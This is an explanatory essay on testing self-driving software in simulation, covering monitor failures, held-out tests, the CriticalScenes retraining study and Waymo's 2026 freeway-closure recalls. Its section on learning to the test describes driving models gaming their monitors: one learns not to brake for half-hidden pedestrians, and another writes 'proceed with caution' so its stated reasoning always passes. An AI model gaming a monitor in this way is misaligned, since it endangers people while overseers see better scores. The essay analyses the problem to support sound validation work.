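A million simulated runs without a failure don't prove that a self-driving system is safe, because they may leave out events that would make it fail. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that even with a perfect simulator, developers must still decide which events to simulate. They have to observe a great deal of real traffic to learn which rare events matter, although cars with human drivers can collect much of the data. If developers repeatedly fix failures until the system passes the same tests, it no longer has the bugs those tests can find, but it may still fail in slightly different scenarios. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox.

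The number of failures testers find can mislead them in a similar way. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost none in operation. One explanation is that the modules with few early faults had received less testing. If a simulator finds 30 failures at junctions and none in construction zones, the developer should check how many construction zones were tested before concluding that the car handles them well.

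Finding no failures can also mean that the monitor doesn't work. Littlewood describes a mathematical model in which the system that judges the tests may be faulty. With one set of starting beliefs, confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 uses fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after more than 17,000 tests without a failure. The passes made it more likely that the judging system was faulty, and in the model, a faulty judging system tends to occur with faulty software. Littlewood was unsure whether confidence would fall this way in practice.

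A smaller effect is that the monitor can miss failures the search triggers. Suppose a search would trigger a defect 90% of the time, and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing the failure. The chance of catching the defect falls to 81%, and an empty result lowers the probability that the defect exists from 50% to 16%, rather than to the 9% it would reach with a perfect monitor.

A report that a search found no failures is more useful if it includes an upper limit on the failure probability and a confidence level. Littlewood gives the example of 4,602 independent uses without a failure, which support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 0.5 in 1,000 with 90%, or below 0.15 in 1,000 with 50%. A developer could therefore make the same evidence sound stronger by quoting only the lowest limit. DNV recommends also stating the assumptions, including that the simulator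 represents the real system well enough and that the traffic model is appropriate.

Simulation that finds no failures can still contribute to a safety argument. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats such results as evidence that strengthens confidence in a vehicle before road tests begin, but warns that even extensive evidence can't distinguish a system without design faults from one whose faults very rarely cause failures.

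### When low yield is worth paying for

A simulator that rarely finds failures is worth its cost when those failures would do more harm than the search costs and cheaper tests would have missed them. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers 104 million miles a year, so a defect that causes one failure every 10 million miles would cause about 10 failures a year. If finding the defect costs $15,000 and the same software would otherwise stay on the road for a year, the developer pays about $1,400 for each failure it prevents, not counting the repair. The cost per prevented failure is higher if the developer would have fixed the defect soon after the first failure on the road.

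For a defect that causes a failure once in 10 billion miles, the same search costs about $1.4 million per prevented failure. That might be reasonable if the failure would probably kill someone, but hardly if it would dent a bumper. Testers usually can't tell in advance which kind they will find, but they can steer the search toward severe outcomes and first repair the failures that are most likely in real traffic.

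The developer also needs enough people to review the alarms, and a way to confirm failures that doesn't rely on the same simulator. Without them, extra runs only add to a list of possible failures that nobody has checked.

The cost of finding the next new failure mode can help the developer decide when to stop. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that assessors predict how much a given number of further tests would reduce the remaining risk, and that certifiers set limits for the risk they will accept. In the example with 40 failures, each failure costs $15,000 to find and review, and about 30% of further failures would be new, so the next new mode would cost about $50,000. If the share fell to 3%, the next new mode would cost about $500,000, and the developer would probably learn more from a simulator or generator with different weaknesses than from more runs of the same one.

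## Fixing what was found and deciding whether to deploy

Suppose testers have used a test track to reproduce a driving system's late braking at the crossing, and have confirmed two other failures in the same system. The engineers can't fix all three at once, and each fix may create new problems.

### Ranking confirmed failures

A common way to set priorities is to multiply severity, the harm one failure would do, by exposure, the number of times the fleet would have that failure. With invented numbers, the three failures might compare like this:

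| Failure | Collisions expected per year | Chance of serious injury in each | Serious injuries expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late for a pedestrian hidden by a van | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Detects a stopped truck too late at night | 0.5 | 60% | 0.3 |
| Scrapes parked cars when pulling out | 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The late brake is the first failure to fix, even though the scrapes would account for most incident reports and a crash into the truck would be the worst single event. The number of collisions per year has to be estimated from real traffic, not from a search method's results.

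Failures that have not yet hurt anyone can also rank high. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, and a collision with a construction worker at freeway speed would probably be fatal. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries in spring, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported none from the 11 in autumn. But if each entry had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, 24 independent entries would produce no collisions about 5% of the time. Seven of the entries happened in one region on one day, so they were probably not independent, which makes the lack of collisions even weaker evidence of safety.

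### Finding the cause

To find the cause of the late braking, engineers can give the planner the pedestrian's exact position from the simulator, as in the experiment with the small indoor car. If the car then brakes after half a second, the planner works and the delay comes from perception.

They still need to know why perception is slow. The neural network may not recognise a half-hidden person, in which case more labelled examples could help. Or it may recognise the person in the first image, but the tracking software waits for three more images before it accepts a new object. At ten images a second, that wait would explain all of the extra 0.3 seconds, and more training data for the network would not remove it.

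### Retesting with new variations

After the repair, engineers rerun the original case and then variations of it. They should set some of these variations aside before the repair begins. Suppose they have 1,000 variations of the crossing and the old software fails in 48% of them. They retrain the system on 700 and hold out 300 with different streets, vehicles and lighting. If the new version fails in 1% of the 700 but 30% of the 300, it has mostly learned the cases it trained on.

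Testers should keep all variations of one street on the same side of the split. If they picked the 300 at random from all 1,000, most would have a near copy among the training cases, with the same van and a pedestrian a few centimetres away. The new version might then fail in only 1% of each set.

Engineers also have to check that the repair hasn't made anything else worse. One way is to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 ordinary scenarios and compare the results one by one, because comparing only the totals can miss new failures. If the old version fails 40 times and the new one 37, the new version might have fixed 12 old failures and added 9 new ones, and engineers need to look at each of those 9.

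A fix can have side effects other than collisions, such as needless hard braking. Suppose the fleet passes a van parked at a crossing 100,000 times a week, and the old version hits a pedestrian in 2 of every million passes, or about once every five weeks. The new version reacts to less distinct shapes and never hits a pedestrian there, but it brakes hard for no reason once in every 1,000 passes. That makes 100 needless hard stops a week, and in each one the driver behind might run into the car.

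### Learning to the test

A system can fit a test too closely even if nobody trains it on the test cases. Suppose engineers produce 20 candidate versions, all of which truly fail in 10% of crossings like this one. They run each version on the same 300 scenarios and keep the one that fails least. A typical version fails about 30 times, but if the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will fail only about 20 times by luck. The engineers would report a failure rate of about 7% for a version no better than the other 19. On 300 new scenarios, that version would fail about 10% of the time.

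Training against a monitor has a similar effect. Suppose a monitor fails to detect half-hidden pedestrians and also penalises unnecessary braking. When the car brakes for a half-hidden pedestrian, the monitor classes the braking as unnecessary and lowers the score. Over many runs, the car learns not to brake for these pedestrians, so it becomes more dangerous even as the monitor flags fewer runs.

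Monitors that read a driving model's stated reasoning have a similar problem. A model trained to avoid mismatches between its text and its path could learn to write "proceed with caution" every time, because almost any path fits that sentence.

A held-out monitor, one that played no part in training, can help show whether retraining fixed the car's failures or mainly taught it what the training monitor accepts. If the training monitor flags 40 of 1,000 runs before retraining and 4 afterwards, while the held-out monitor flags 50 and then 45, the car has mainly learned to satisfy the training monitor. If the held-out monitor's count fell from 50 to 5 instead, that would be much better evidence that the failures were fixed. It would still not be conclusive, because both monitors may miss the same failures.

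Held-out scenarios and monitors also become less useful as tests with repeated use. Each time engineers adjust the software in response to held-out failures, those scenarios become part of the training process, and the same happens to a held-out monitor. Testers can limit this by using the held-out set only for versions they seriously intend to release, and by regularly replacing it.

### CriticalScenes

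Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, tested whether retraining on generated danger makes a driving model safer outside the generator that produced the danger. Their program turns ordinary recorded drives into near-collisions:

1. It picks a point that the recorded car will reach 5 to 15 seconds later, and another vehicle from the recording that it can draw convincingly from the required angles.
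2. It plans a path that brings this vehicle to the point at the same moment as the car, so the recorded drive would now end in a collision.
3. It calculates a way for the car to escape by steering or braking.
4. It renders the camera images, and a second model repairs visual faults. Automatic checks and a visual inspection remove bad scenes.

The program made 1,060 attempts from 53 recorded scenes, and 188 scenarios passed all the checks. Theocharous and colleagues retrained two driving models, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary recorded scenes, leaving the perception parts of both models unchanged. They kept all scenarios made from the same recording together, in either the training set or the test set.

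The main test used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs streets with different software. Each version drove 2,000 runs on a collision course:

| Version | Collisions, oncoming vehicle | Stationary vehicle | Vehicle from the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
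| SparseDrive, more paths to choose from | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, more paths and retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive selects its path from a fixed set of shapes. Theocharous and colleagues enlarged this set from 18 to 27 by adding evasive manoeuvres from the generated scenarios, then retrained the model, and collisions fell by almost half. The larger set alone made the model slightly worse, so the retraining was responsible for the improvement.

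UniAD barely improved, but a tester who had used only held-out scenarios from the same generator would have expected it to improve more than SparseDrive. On 20 of these scenarios, Theocharous and colleagues checked each model's planned path three seconds ahead without letting the model drive. The share of paths that hit something fell by 62% for UniAD (from 9.64% to 3.63%) and by 29% for SparseDrive (from 10.82% to 7.69%). In NeuroNCAP, the reductions were 2% for UniAD and 46% for SparseDrive. NeuroNCAP uses a different generator and also lets the model drive, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference caused the reversal. The cause hardly matters to someone deciding on a release, because a held-out set that shared both the generator and the scoring method gave the wrong ranking either way.

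After retraining, SparseDrive also scored worse on ordinary recorded drives. Its planned position after three seconds was 1.62 m from where the human driver went, up from 0.95 m, and the share of planned paths with a collision rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. A path that differs from the human's is not necessarily worse, but a developer would have to investigate the increase in collisions. UniAD's ordinary driving stayed about the same.

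SparseDrive did best after two rounds of training and got worse with more, so Theocharous and colleagues reported the second-round version. If they chose it by its NeuroNCAP results, the 28.2% crash rate is slightly too low, as with the best of the 20 versions above. But choosing among five rounds is very unlikely to explain a fall of 24.5 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that NeuroNCAP and the training scenarios both come from nuScenes recordings. All the threats were vehicles, so the experiment didn't test how the model handles hidden pedestrians. The model also still crashes in 28% of dangerous situations, so it is far from ready for the road.

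### Simulation in a release decision

Waymo has described its process twice. The older account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), explains that Waymo judged its driving software on how well it avoided crashes, completed trips without a driver, and followed the rules of the road. Engineers ran the software through simulated scenarios with a known requirement, and they ran "simulated deployments" to measure its overall performance. Some of these replayed large numbers of recorded drives. Others began where a human safety driver had taken over on a real road, and computed what the car would have done if the driver had not.

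The second method uses simulation for something road testing can't do. When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, the road record contains no collision, and only a simulation can estimate whether one would have happened if the driver hadn't braked. The reality gap affects this estimate, as it does any simulated result.

Waymo finally decided whether a specific configuration of the driving system was ready for a specific place and use. Webb, Smith and colleagues describe an ordered review that combined all the test results with "safety and engineering judgment", so no simulated score automatically led to approval.

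In 2025, Waymo published twelve acceptance criteria, summarised in *Safe to Deploy*. The company applies them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria broadly cover whether the system meets its stated requirements and performs well in the place and use planned for it, and whether Waymo has reduced the known risks and can detect new ones after release. Waymo says no single metric is enough. A steering committee and a Safety Board of senior executives then decide whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance.

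Setting targets in advance guards against the temptation to relax them when a release is late. But Waymo both sets the targets and decides whether it has met them. *Safe to Deploy* doesn't mention simulation or give numerical thresholds, so it doesn't show how many simulated failures would stop a release, or whether a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another.

European law requires more from the simulator. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in August 2022 for fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer can use simulation as evidence for approval if it shows that its tools are credible. Credibility depends on five properties: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the system and conditions under assessment. The manufacturer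 must also compare simulated results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. Guidelines from the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum take a similar approach. At the crossing, the manufacturer would have to show that the simulated brakes and the simulated view past the van match the real ones.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's two 2026 recalls over closed freeway lanes show how hard it is to know that a repair has worked. The main record of the first is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on June 17 and amended on July 2. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report what Waymo told the regulator about the second.

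| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned freeway work zones in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramps |
| From April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has "operational mitigations" in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software on all 3,871 affected cars |
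| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes that cones marked as closed |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo recalls all 4,488 cars |

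Judging by the date, the three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame on November 5 appear to be among the group of eight. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the entries kept recurring despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. As of November 30, keeping the cars off freeways was the only remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

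#### What Waymo disclosed about the repair

In the June filing, Waymo attributes the entries to the car failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing doesn't establish how many of the 13 entries had each cause.

The version that NHTSA received on June 17 describes the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols", although Waymo had begun to install new software the day before. According to the amended version, the new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and expanded its remote assistance for cars that entered one anyway.

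Neither version mentions simulation, track tests or the number of scenarios tested, for either the original software or the remedy. The form has fields for the defect, the chronology and the repair, but none for evidence that the repair works. Waymo may have tested the June software very thoroughly, but the filing doesn't show whether it did.

The incident counts don't show whether that software helped either. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The rate per closure fell by more than two thirds if Waymo's cars passed three times as many closures in autumn, but rose if they passed half as many. The second recall also covers a newer generation of the driving system, which the first did not.

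After the June recall, Koopman criticised Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for repeating a pattern he had seen in its handling of flooded roads and stopped school buses. Each time, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and a recall came after prominent news reports. He argued that this calls into question how Waymo validates such fixes. The entries on November 9, three days after another update, strengthen his argument but don't show which step of the validation failed.

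#### What would have exposed the failure

From the two causes in the filing, it is possible to work out what a simulated test would have needed:

| Cause | What the generator has to produce | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not recognise the closure | Realistic sensor data of closure signs and cones, in different layouts and light | Where the closure really is, from the simulator's own record |
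| The car enters the closed lane to avoid something else | A closed lane beside a second hazard, with gaps between the cones that a car fits through | That the second hazard does not justify entering the lane |

A closed lane beside a second hazard is a typical corner case, because each is ordinary but the two rarely occur together. Suppose a generator puts a lane closure in one of every 200 freeway scenarios, and in one of every 50 of those it adds a hazard that could lead the car to leave the open lane. Only one run in 10,000 then contains both. If the car enters the closed lane in a tenth of those runs, testers will see the failure about once in 100,000 runs, even though they have simulated about 500 closures. They could make the failure far more common in simulation by setting the generator to combine closures with queues, stopped cars and debris.

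A monitor that looks only for collisions would have accepted all 24 entries. So would a safe-distance rule, provided that nobody was near the car. A suitable rule in temporal logic is

G (*c*(*t*) ≥ 0)

where *c*(*t*) is the distance from the car to the edge of the closed lane, with a negative value when any part of the car is inside. The position of that edge has to come from the simulator, because the driving system may not have recognised the closure.

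The rule also needs exceptions. A car that crosses the line by 30 cm for a second to avoid a crash may have done the right thing, and a car that follows a worker's signal into a coned-off lane has. The monitor therefore needs a ranking of hazards that differs from the planner's. If it uses the same ranking, it will also rate the hazard in the open lane as worth avoiding and accept the run. It should also measure how long the car stays in the coned-off lane and how fast it drives there, because driving at speed through a work zone is much worse than a brief swerve.

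Two other Waymo recalls involved events that a short test could miss. In the school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus started moving again too early. A simulated run that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a pass. Claims Journal reported that the other recall, on the same day as the one for closed lanes, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This resembles the situation at the crossing, except that the person was visible first and hidden afterwards. A generator could produce this case by moving the van.

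### Release, restrict or wait

After testing, the developer can release the new version, release it with limits on where or how it drives, or hold it back.

A restriction makes sense if the car can reliably detect when it applies. As an interim remedy in its recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a permanent repair, according to NHTSA. But floods and roadworks can appear where no map shows them. In April, Waymo responded to the Phoenix entries with measures for freeway closures, and a month later seven cars drove into closed lanes elsewhere. Koopman concludes that such restrictions "are hard to pull off in practice". A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to follow, because a car can always determine from its map whether it is on a freeway.

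Restrictions can also move risk instead of removing it. A car banned from the freeway takes city streets, where it meets more pedestrians. If the ban adds 100,000 approaches a week to crossings with parked vans, and the late-braking fault has not been fixed, it adds about one collision every five weeks. The developer should compare these collisions with the harm the ban is likely to prevent.

At the crossing itself, a speed limit is probably the better restriction. If the car slows from 12 m/s to 10 m/s whenever a parked vehicle hides part of a crossing, even the version that brakes late stops short of the pedestrian. Slowing down over the last 50 m adds less than a second to the trip. The limit also helps if the repair is incomplete, because it doesn't depend on the car recognising the pedestrian sooner.

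Waiting is the safest way to handle the known failure, but it can expose people to other risks. If the new version also fixes other defects, the fleet keeps those defects for longer. And if robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests, some people who can't get one will travel in a more dangerous car. This safety comparison is a weaker argument for deploying a specific feature with a known defect, because Waymo's overall record may be good even if its driving near roadworks is not.

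A developer can also collect more evidence before it chooses. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If such a test fleet passed 500 closures a week and specialists had to prevent no entries for six weeks, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures. If the full fleet passed 5,000 closures a week, that could still mean up to five entries a week, more than in most weeks of October. To show that the full fleet would enter fewer than one closure every ten weeks, the test fleet would have to pass 150,000 closures without such an entry, which would take almost six years.

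The DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets Waymo return to freeways. It has not set a date. Simulation could shorten the process, but only if the simulated closures resemble real ones closely enough and the monitor recognises when a car enters one.
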